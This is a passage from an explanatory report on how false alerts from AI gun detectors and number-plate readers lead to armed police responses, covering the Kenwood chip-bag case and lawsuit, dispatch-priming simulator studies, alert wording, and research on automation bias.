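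Accounts of what the software reacted to also differ. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the system reacted to the position and angle of his hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and did not detect a chip bag as a threat. Allen did not find the image ambiguous. "It looked like a bag of chips," he said after police showed it to him.

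The inspector general had received complaints that the algorithm targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour, and found no bias. The reason given in The Baltimore Banner's report is that the software analyses only a moving object and does not use race or gender. Even without race as an input, the software could make more mistakes about some students than others, for example if a dark object is harder to tell from a dark-skinned hand in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false-alarm rates for different groups of students under similar conditions.

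Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected the finding. He still believed that racial bias had played a part, and he doubted that the technology works properly on Black people, especially those with dark skin. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. There is no public evidence that she would have acted differently, but a finding about the software could not settle this, because contacting the authorities was a human decision made after the alert.

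The district replied that the inspector general had confirmed its account of events, and it agreed to adopt the recommendations. It told WMAR that it had retrained all administrators in November 2025, with county police taking part, and that police had reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedures. Retraining should make this mistake less likely, but it would be more reliable to have the dispatch system show when an alert has been cancelled, so that nobody has to remember to check.

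### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials. They allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that Omnilert was negligent, and that school officials had no adequate procedures for preventing an armed response to a false alert. According to *Omnilert*, a case summary by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students want damages and a court order. The order would bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detector, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

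The Baltimore County school district had a protocol, and its staff used it to cancel the alert within two minutes. The students' claim that officials had used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts," quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), is therefore too broad. Their narrower allegation, that nothing stopped a cancelled alert from sending officers out, is consistent with the district's own timeline.

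The students also allege that the alert gave a 90% probability that there was a gun on campus, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). If it did, the number was badly misleading, because fewer than 1 in 100 alerts in the district had needed police. A classifier's score can mean that an image strongly resembles the guns in its training data, which is different from a 90% chance that this student has one. A principal who sees "90%" has no reason to know the difference and would find it hard not to act.

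The lawyers propose several changes to how alerts reach police:

- Cancellations would go into the dispatch system automatically.
- Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and would tell officers when a call began with an AI alert.
- Nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed.

The automatic log seems the most useful of these, because it would have worked at Kenwood even if the principal, the resource officer and the precinct had all made the same mistakes, as long as the dispatcher could match the call to the alert. Matching them could be difficult, because a call about a suspicious person at a school may not mention Omnilert. A dispatcher who wrongly matched a call to a cancelled alert could also keep officers from responding to a real gunman, so dispatchers would have to ask callers how they know about the weapon. The rule about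 overriding cancellations needs an exception for new evidence, since a witness who has just seen a gun should not have to wait for a group decision.

The school district is keeping the system, as TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported.

### Number-plate readers

Checking a number-plate reader's alert ought to be much easier than interpreting a blurry object in someone's hand, because the officer can compare the plate with the wanted number and the car with the description in the record. Police have nevertheless held innocent drivers at gunpoint because nobody made these comparisons.

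In Denise Green's case, described earlier, the dispatcher knew that the wanted plate number belonged to a truck, and Sergeant Kim could see that Green was driving a car, but nobody compared the two facts.

The trial judge ruled for the city without a trial, finding that Kim had made an honest and reasonable mistake. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2014 in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*. Both sides accepted that an unconfirmed hit from a plate reader does not by itself justify a stop. The court held that a jury could find it unreasonable for Kim to stop Green without reading her whole plate, since nothing had prevented him from reading it. A jury could also find that the guns and handcuffs turned the stop into an arrest without probable cause, and that the force was excessive. The court left open whether the officers had broken the law, but held that their reliance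 on colleagues and a machine was not enough to keep the case from a jury.

In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was in her SUV with four girls, the youngest of them six. Officers drew their guns, had the family lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls. Her plate number matched that of a stolen vehicle, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with Montana plates, and her SUV had Colorado plates. Checking the state or the type of vehicle, and not only the number, would have exposed the mistake before anyone got out of a car. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

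Old records cause a different problem. Gilliam's SUV had itself been stolen earlier that year and recovered, which police suggested might have added to the confusion. If a recovered car stays on the list of stolen vehicles, its plate, colour and model will all match the record, so an officer can do every visual check correctly and still stop its owner. The officer can only find the error by asking the agency that made the entry whether it is still current. As in the Kenwood failure, somebody has already corrected the information, but the officer is acting on the uncorrected version.

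| Case | What was wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2009 | The machine misread one character | Reading the full plate, or comparing the car with the record |
| Aurora, 2020 | The number matched a different vehicle from another state | Comparing the state and vehicle type |
| Kenwood, 2025 | Reviewers had cancelled the alert | Asking the safety office for the alert's status |

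All of these checks are quick and would do little harm in a real emergency, especially with stolen cars, because an officer can usually follow at a distance while a dispatcher looks up the record.

### Live video and drones

An alert shows what a camera recorded at one moment, and the scene may have changed by the time police act on it. When the Kenwood principal reported the alert, the image was 13 minutes old. The live camera would probably have shown four teenagers waiting for a ride. Officers could have learned from it that nobody was threatening anyone, so they had time to approach more cautiously. It would not have proved that the teenagers were unarmed, because a student holding a gun at 7:04 could have had it in his pocket by 7:17.

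Drones let police take the same kind of look in places without cameras. The police department in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. A pilot watches the video and briefs officers on their way. In one case the department describes, a caller reported a man waving a gun near a taco shop. The pilot saw him light a cigarette with the "gun", and the officers learned before they arrived that it was a lighter.

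This is how a further check ought to work, and it plausibly prevents a shooting sometimes. But this is only one call, chosen by the department that runs the programme. Departments also publish how many calls their drones resolve without a patrol car. Those figures are more useful, since officers can't use force on someone they never meet, but reading them as a reduction in force overstates the benefit. Suppose a drone lets a department skip a quarter of its trips. On most of the skipped calls, the drone will have found nobody, or nothing wrong, and officers would seldom have used force anyway, so force might fall by only a few percent.

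Drones could also lead to more force. A pilot may mistake a phone for a pistol, and officers may trust the pilot's report more than a caller's because a colleague was watching live. A drone can also follow someone who would otherwise have walked away before police arrived, so officers confront a person they would have missed. To find out whether drones increase or reduce force overall, a department would have to compare force on similar calls with and without a drone available, including calls that no officer attended.

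Live video, like any other check, also does not ensure that the officers learn the result. Omnilert sent Baltimore County's staff a short video with the still image, and they assessed the alert correctly in two minutes. A drone over Kenwood at 7:20 would have helped only if its pilot could speak directly to the officers in the cars.

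## How the wording of an alert changes the decision to shoot

What officers hear on the way to a call strongly affects whether they shoot by mistake, at least in simulators. When officers in the main experiment expected a gun, 62% shot a man who pulled out a phone, compared with 6% when they expected a phone. The messages imitated a human dispatcher, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomised the wording of a machine's alert and measured whether police or guards used force. The case for wording alerts carefully therefore rests on an inference from these results. The inference is probably sound, because patrol officers often get a machine's alert as an ordinary radio message, as they did at Kenwood.

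### Taylor's simulator experiment

For *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested 306 working officers from 18 agencies. Each officer stood with a laser pistol in front of a screen and listened to a call about a possible trespass by an unfamiliar man who was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. Another third heard an update that he "appears to be holding a gun", and the rest heard that he "appears to be talking on a cell phone".

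A video then showed a man who matched the description, facing the officer with his hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled it out fast. Half the officers saw him point a phone at them as if to film, and the other half saw him point a handgun. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives the results for both videos:

| Update the officer heard | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
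|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| Appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| Appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

Only about 50 officers experienced each combination, so the percentages are imprecise. The gun update raised mistaken shootings by 34 percentage points compared with no update, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 52 points. The true effect is therefore very unlikely to be zero.

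The percentages should not be applied to real calls. Police almost never shoot anyone on a trespass call, and Taylor built a scene in which a man hides his hand and then thrusts something at the officer. The comparison between groups is more informative because everyone who saw the phone video saw the same movement.

Officers who got the gun update heard only that the man "appears to be" holding a gun, and most of them still shot him when he produced a phone. Taylor did not test a blunter version, so the hedged wording may have helped a little. But changing an alert from "gun detected" to "possible gun" may not be enough to prevent mistaken shootings.

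Officers seemed unaware of the effect. Taylor told Inlander, in *Study*, that when he asked them afterwards why they had or hadn't fired, they often mentioned how the man's hand came out of his pocket, but "none of them brought up the dispatch information". An officer who honestly tells investigators after a real shooting that an alert made no difference may therefore be wrong.

Taylor attributes the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's existing beliefs. He rejects the idea that officers simply put their own safety first. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he said they "tended to err on the side of not making an error". The phone group's results support this view, since 94% of those officers did not shoot when a stranger thrust a dark object at them.

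Unlike Taylor's study, Forepaugh's *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (2020) found that undergraduates who expected a threat in realistic shooting simulations made more accurate decisions and were no more likely to shoot an unarmed person. Taylor's result deserves much more weight, because Forepaugh's study was a master's thesis with a small sample of students. Still, the thesis suggests that the effect depends on the scene and may be weaker when the suspect's behaviour is easier to read.

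### Why a warning is hard to ignore

A false warning might make an officer readier to shoot before seeing anything, or it might change how the officer interprets the object. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, separated these two effects with a drift diffusion model, which treats a quick decision as a build-up of noisy evidence.

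In the model, evidence moves up and down between a floor at 0, where the person decides not to shoot, and a ceiling at α, where they decide to shoot. It starts at β × α. A β above 0.5 means the person leans towards shooting before the object appears. The evidence then moves at an average speed δ, called the drift rate, which is positive if the object looks like a gun and negative if it looks harmless. A higher ceiling means more caution, because the person needs more evidence for either choice. A fourth parameter covers the time spent on seeing the object and pressing the button. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, then

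probability of shooting = (1 − e^(−2δβα)) / (1 − e^(−2δα))

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = −2 for a man holding a phone, the probability of shooting him is 12%.

The participants did a computer task. They saw photographs of Black and white men holding either a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a soda can, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, a message on the screen gave the man's race and sex, always correctly. Half the messages also described him as armed, and participants knew that this would generally, but not always, be true. It was true 75% of the time. In the largest experiment with officers, the error rates were:

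| Error | Officers, no weapon message | Officers, "armed" | Students, no weapon message | Students, "armed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed man | 13.3% | 21.7% | 18.5% | 29.2% |
| Did not shoot an armed man | 25.0% | 14.5% | 32.9% | 18.9% |

Correct warnings prevented 10.5 missed guns per 100 armed men, while false warnings caused 8.4 extra mistaken shootings per 100 unarmed men. If both errors are equally bad, the warning does more good than harm when it is right more than about 44% of the time. In the earlier worked example, only 8.7% of the detector's alerts were correct. For every 1,000 of its alerts, these rates imply about 9 fewer missed guns and 77 more mistaken shootings.

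That calculation is rough, because officers might learn to discount a warning that is usually wrong, and the trials without a weapon message weren't neutral, since only a quarter of the men in them were armed. But it shows why a warning that helps in an experiment, where it is usually right, could do harm when it comes from a detector that is usually wrong.

In the model, the warning mainly changed the drift rate, the speed at which evidence moves towards a decision. Evidence moved faster towards "shoot" when the warning was correct and more slowly towards "don't shoot" when it was wrong, as if the phone looked less like a phone. The starting point also moved, but towards *not* shooting, which the researchers had not expected. To check whether the model was at fault, they ran another experiment that rewarded shooting or not shooting with points, and there the starting point moved in the expected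 direction. Their best guess is that people knew the warning might be wrong and overcorrected for it.

In the invented example, weakening the drift rate by 0.57, as happened in the first experiment, raises the probability of shooting the man with the phone from 12% to 19%. If β also falls by 0.07, the shift toward caution seen in the same experiment, the probability drops to 15%, still above the original 12%.

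Several participants said they had tried to ignore the message, but the results show that they failed. Johnson and his colleagues suggest that a warning changes the question people ask from what the object is to whether it is a gun. If so, telling officers to treat alerts with caution will have a limited effect, and keeping false reports that a person is armed out of the message would do more.

In the same experiments, students shot 23.1% of unarmed Black men and 18.3% of unarmed white men when they got no message. Officers showed no significant difference in whom they shot, but they leaned more toward shooting at the start of the decision when the man was Black. With a message, the bias disappeared in both groups, even when the message gave only the man's race. The two seconds' notice may have given people time to control a stereotype.

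The evidence does not show that alerts make police decisions fairer. In Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson and colleagues (2025), *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, 659 Milwaukee officers used a realistic handgun to respond to videos. They mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. The ratio was about 1.5, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.0, according to Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025). The bias arose while officers were judging the object, not from an initial leaning toward shooting. The earlier computer task found the reverse for officers. The simulator is closer to police work, so its result probably matters more.

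Participants in computer tasks are never in danger. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* also points out that they must shoot whenever they see a gun, whereas for real officers a gun is only one part of judging a threat. Taylor's simulator is more realistic, and it produced the same pattern with a larger effect.

### How a label carries over to the scene

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from the priority codes that 911 call-takers assign. Gillooly (2022), in *Lights and Sirens*, studied 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults in southeast Michigan. Some call-takers rated far more of these calls as high priority than their colleagues did, and calls reached call-takers almost at random. Similar calls could therefore get different codes by chance, much as they would in an experiment.

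Officers who went to a call coded high priority were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate it high priority themselves at the scene. The effect was strongest for mental health crises. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's summary of the study, police were six times as likely to give these calls a high rating if an alarmist call-taker had handled them, and twice as likely for assaults.

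Priming is a natural explanation, but officers also drive faster to high-priority calls, so they may arrive while the crisis is still at its worst and rate it accurately. Some may simply leave the dispatcher's code unchanged. Gillooly did not measure force, so the study shows that a label can persist after the officer arrives, but not that it makes the officer more violent.

A label can also affect the use of force by determining which officers respond. *Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024) reports that in Columbus, Ohio, the code "person with a gun" requires a sergeant, a helicopter and at least two officers, one of them trained with a shotgun or rifle. A suicide attempt requires two officers, one of them trained in crisis intervention. If a suicidal man may have a gun, the call-taker's choice between these codes decides which team is sent.

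Pandey used a language model to group calls with similar written summaries and compared them by the race of the person involved. In mental health crises that might involve a gun, call-takers chose "person with a gun" 6.2 percentage points (29%) more often when the person was not white. In domestic conflicts the gap was 9.6 points (34%). The study found weak evidence that the codes led to more arrests in domestic conflicts, and no such evidence for other calls.

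If a camera alert is labelled "gun detected", a call-taker would presumably choose "person with a gun" as the call type almost automatically. The vendor's wording would then lead police to deploy a rifle and a helicopter.

### How doubt disappears on the way to the officer

Dispatch systems tend to remove uncertainty that the original source took care to express. Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, traced this through the recordings that preceded the 2009 arrest of Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. after police came to his house.

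The caller reported that two men had pushed their way through a front door. She said that she didn't know what was happening, that the men had suitcases, and that they might live there. When the call-taker asked whether they might have been breaking in, she would not say so, but he coded the call as breaking and entering anyway. The dispatcher radioed that two suspects had "barged their way into the home" and had suitcases. The caller had mentioned the suitcases as a sign that the men might live there, but over the radio the suitcases sounded like part of a burglary. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there.

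Gillooly, who has worked as a call-taker, says the software requires a code for every incident and that training treats sending too many police as safer than sending too few. Before the 2014 shooting of Tamir Rice in Cleveland, a 911 caller said that the gun was "probably fake" and that the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher did not pass this on. An officer fatally shot Rice, who was 12 and had an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. A fuller message would have given the officer a reason to stop farther away and look, though nobody can know whether it would have saved Rice.

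Machine alerts pass through more hands than most 911 calls, so they have more chances to lose their doubt. Here is an invented example from a warehouse with a gun-detecting camera:

| Stage | Message | What the next person never learns |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Object in right hand resembles a handgun, score 0.71, seen in two frames | |
| Vendor's reviewer | Possible handgun, image blurred, could be a phone | That the object appeared in only two frames |
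| Security guard, calling 911 | Our system has picked up a man with a gun at the loading dock | That it could be a phone |
| Call-taker | Code: person with a gun, priority 1 | That a camera system reported it |
| Dispatcher, by radio | Man with a gun, loading dock, 40 Mill Road | |

Each of these people shortened the message for a sensible reason, and none of them lied. But the officers now think somebody has seen a gun. They also don't know that only 3 of this camera's last 200 alerts involved a weapon, because the alert never included that.

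The dispatcher could instead say:

> "Camera alert, not a witness. Man at the loading dock, 40 Mill Road, dark object in right hand. Reviewer can't tell if it's a phone or a handgun. No shots or threats reported. Stay behind cover and look before you make contact."

This takes perhaps ten seconds longer to say. It gives officers the same reason to take cover, along with a reason to look at his hands before deciding what he is holding. The patrol car's screen could carry the details that don't fit on the radio:

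- the time of the image and a link to the live camera
- the count of 3 weapons in the last 200 alerts
- whether anyone has confirmed or cancelled the alert since

To pass on doubt about a report, dispatch software needs a place to record it. Gillooly proposes a box that call-takers can tick when a caller is very unsure. Johnson and his colleagues suggest that dispatchers ask callers how confident they are and pass the answer on. For machine alerts, the software could fill in the source and the alert's record automatically.

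### Choosing words, numbers and pictures for a machine alert

Taylor thinks his result applies beyond dispatchers. He told Forensic, in *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, that inaccurate information "can affect decision-making in general". A phone notification with a picture and the words "gun detected" probably affects decisions too. But officers might trust a machine more or less than a dispatcher, so the size of the effect is unknown.

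Taylor's set-up could test the effect of wording with little more than new recordings. One group of officers would hear "gun detected", another "possible gun", and a third "camera alert, object not identified". If the true rates of mistaken shooting were 62% for one wording and 45% for another, about 130 officers per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some officers in each group should face an armed suspect, so that researchers could also measure how much each wording slows their response.

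Until someone does this, the evidence on specific design choices comes mostly from people who are not deciding whether to shoot.

"Possible gun" conveys the uncertainty better than "gun detected", but it could mean anything from a 1% to a 60% chance. A probability would be more precise, provided it was the right one. In the warehouse, the chance that an alert is for a real gun is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. An officer could easily mistake the classifier's score of 0.71 for that chance, and could misread the 90% figure alleged in the Kenwood lawsuit the same way. A display should leave the score out unless the vendor has checked it against what responders at that site found.

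Graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, tell people how likely a threat is, while plain alarms only sound or stay silent. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared plain alarms, likelihood alarms and automated decisions at three levels of reliability in a simulated subway checkpoint. Likelihood alarms helped people tell dangerous bags from safe ones when the system was less reliable, but could slow them down and make them do worse when it was very reliable. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots watching for other aircraft did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one.

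Weapon detectors' alerts are usually wrong, so Zhou's result supports grading them. But an officer facing a man with his hand in his pocket can't look at the image again, as a baggage screener can. Grades are therefore likely to be most useful to verifiers and dispatchers, who have time to think about them. A red or amber banner is also a graded alert, but it is useful only if everyone knows how often red alerts are right. If red instead reflects how bad a shooting would be, every gun alert will be red, and the colour will alarm people without indicating how likely the alert is to be right.

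Stating the source, as in "Camera alert, no witness", costs only a few words and tells an officer what kind of mistake to expect.

Pictures let officers form their own view, which seems a clear advantage when the software has mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. But a picture could also mislead officers if it arrives with a red box around the hand and the word "gun" above it, because they would see the software's label before looking at the object. A safer design might show the plain image and a few seconds of video first, then add the label, though this is a guess. An officer who is driving shouldn't be studying photographs in any case.

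Corrections are a harder problem because people tend to stick with their first interpretation. In Taylor's experiment, officers who expected a phone still shot when they saw a gun, so clear evidence can override an expectation. But most of those who expected a gun didn't change their minds in time when they saw a phone. No officer received a correction before meeting the man, so the experiment can't show how well one would work. A prudent dispatcher would state the new fact and withdraw the old one together ("Reviewer now says it's a phone. There is no report of a gun."), and would ask every car to acknowledge the correction.

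Training may help officers drop a first impression. J-PAL (2025), a research centre that runs randomised trials, reports on a Chicago police course that taught officers to consider different interpretations of a situation. In tests afterwards, officers who had taken the course processed ambiguous scenes more thoroughly and efficiently than those who had not. These results do not show whether the course makes officers better at recognising that an alert they first believed is false.

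### The case for strong warnings

A blunt warning might save an officer's life. In an experiment described in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer who is not expecting a gun will be slower still. Taylor noticed that officers who had heard about a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun, though he reported this as an observation, not a measured result.

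Johnson found a similar effect, with the word "armed" cutting officers' failures to shoot armed men from 25.0% to 14.5%. A police chief who reads only Taylor's 62% figure might tone down every warning, and some officers could die as a result.

This is a good reason to warn officers whenever there may be a gun, but a weaker reason to sound certain that there is one. If a suspect can fire before an officer who is already aiming, shooting slightly faster offers the officer limited protection. Distance and cover offer much more, and officers can take cover for an unidentified object just as they would for a confirmed gun. The dispatcher should therefore give firm tactical instructions ("stay behind cover") while being open about any uncertainty in the evidence ("reviewer can't tell what it is").

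Strong warnings also become less effective if they are usually wrong. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021), a study of airport security screeners, describes how operators who experience many false alarms can start to ignore them. If a department radios "man with a gun" for every camera alert, its officers may eventually approach someone who is armed without enough caution.

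Reassuring messages need the same care. Radioing "It's probably a phone" based on a blurred image would be dangerous, because it could slow an officer's response if the object turned out to be a gun. In Taylor's experiment, officers who heard nothing about an object mistakenly fired at the phone less than half as often as those who had heard about a gun, and all of them fired at the gun. When a verifier can't tell what someone is holding, it is probably safest to say that the object hasn't been identified.

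## When people follow a machine's threat assessment and when they reject it

In experiments, people usually defer to a machine's threat assessment when they are unsure of the answer and can't check it, but they defer much less when they can see the answer for themselves. Dutch police officers trusted advice more when it fitted what they already thought, so when a machine makes the same mistake as an officer, its advice may reinforce the officer's mistake. None of these experiments measured real force or put anyone in physical danger, so any conclusion about a street stop is an inference.

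### Following, missing and rejecting

The officers who stopped Denise Green acted on a wrong alert, and researchers call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, someone misses a danger because the machine gave no alert, as when a guard lets through a student with a knife because the scanner didn't go off. Both are forms of automation bias. An officer who dismisses a correct gun alert, thinking the object is probably another umbrella, shows algorithm aversion.

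Militaries have killed people by mistake both when they relied on a machine's assessment and when they rejected it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to both, as did a standing practice of relying on the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Overruling a machine is therefore not always the cautious choice. A police officer who doesn't believe a system that identifies an object as a phone may shoot.

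Following a machine isn't a mistake in itself either. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, a machine does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p(1 − q))

This is above one half whenever the machine is more accurate than the person. Someone who is right 70% of the time should give way to a machine that is right 80% of the time, because the machine will be right in 63% of their disagreements. If the machine is only guessing, it will be right in 30% of them. The difficulty is that people rarely know q. (The formula suits tasks where threats and harmless cases are about equally common, as in many experiments. For guns in schools, the share of alerts that are correct is a better guide.)

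### Deferring to a robot that guessed

Holbrook and colleagues designed their drone-strike exercise to make people unsure. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right. The robot had told them at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

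| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the first experiment, people's initial answers were right 72% of the time. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreements were right only when the person was wrong. About 72% of them were therefore wrong, but people still deferred to the robot in most cases.

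People gave way to the machine more often when they were less sure of their answer. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 66 out of 100 for answers they kept and 49 for answers they reversed. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so advice to hold fire had somewhat more influence than advice to shoot.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of disputed identifications when a humanoid robot spoke and gestured, and 65.1% when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. This suggests that police alerts, which are mostly text, influence people almost as much as a humanoid robot would. The online participants also rated the robots' ability at the task well above their own (3.8 against 2.9 out of 5). Deferring would have been sensible if they were right, but they had no evidence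 that the robots were any good.

This is probably close to a worst case, because participants could not look at the symbol again. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task did not resemble real military procedures and wasn't especially stressful, and they call for tests with soldiers and police.

Long experience with a machine doesn't seem to remove its influence. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again. No group answered repeatedly without advice,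 so some cadets may have changed their choice only because they were asked again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the changes aren't evidence that cadets made mistakes.

### When people can check the answer

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right half the time, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through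 it.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is far below the rates in the drone exercise, partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Advice that is randomly right half the time contradicts about half of all answers, however skilled the person is. If people almost never changed an answer that the adviser supported, as in the drone exercise, they changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

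Participants who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% at the top. They attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and a change of answer could be for the better. Still, a vendor's one-hour demonstration might move police officers from the bottom of the range to the middle, where people were most likely to change their answers.

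People who had got every practice round right also changed their answer after AI advice less often (18% of the time) than those who had got none right (over 25%).

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues ran the same survey with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

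Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), while the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made the error. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates roughly doubled, to 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The public still followed wrong advice about twice as often as cadets did.

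The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figures don't support that conclusion. The AI's advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so these figures would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice. Such a high rate is plausible only if the count includes people whose first answer already matched the AI's advice and who had no reason to change it. It is therefore unclear how often people rejected correct advice.

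The researchers suggest that West Point's training made the cadets more discerning. That is plausible, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they did so three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, which is barely better than chance. The two groups still differed in how often they followed wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

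Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Relying on such descriptions is reasonable if they are true, but the "tested" advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others. A police department that relies on a vendor's account of its own testing could be misled in the same way.

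### Advice that fits an officer's own judgement

Only one of the four main experiments used serving police. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), gave 124 Dutch officers short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario the offenders had fled, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept them. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places at random. The researchers already knew from interviews with other officers which place police would favour. Cash-machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway, so officers would expect to wait near the slip road.

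Officers rated their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. In the 294 scenarios they completed, the averages were:

| Recommended place | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The one police would favour | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice slightly more when it fitted police judgement, and the difference was statistically significant. This is a form of confirmation bias, which Taylor also used to explain his dispatch results. Explanations, such as a sentence about why robbers use the motorway, made no significant difference. Their estimated benefit was 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), so a small effect remains possible.

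Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI and can correct some of its mistakes, but their evidence is limited. Neither of the places officers could choose was wrong, so the experiment couldn't count errors. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it, but even unwelcome advice scored above the midpoint of the trust scale. The analysis also left out a group of officers who received no advice, so it doesn't show how many choices the AI changed.

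The researchers' other warning matters more for the use of force. An officer who rejects advice only when it feels wrong will not catch errors that feel right. Suppose 1,000 unarmed people walk past an officer and a camera system, and each wrongly suspects 50 of them. The officer stops only people whom both suspect. If their errors are independent, the officer stops two or three people. If the officer suspects half of the people the camera flags, the officer stops 25. Their errors could easily overlap this much, because a dark object in a badly lit hand may fool both. Software trained on past police decisions may also have learned officers' mistakes.

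The officer may also feel surer about those 25 people than about anyone else. In the drone exercise, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on the 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. An officer with that extra confidence might handcuff someone without asking questions first, though nobody has tested this.

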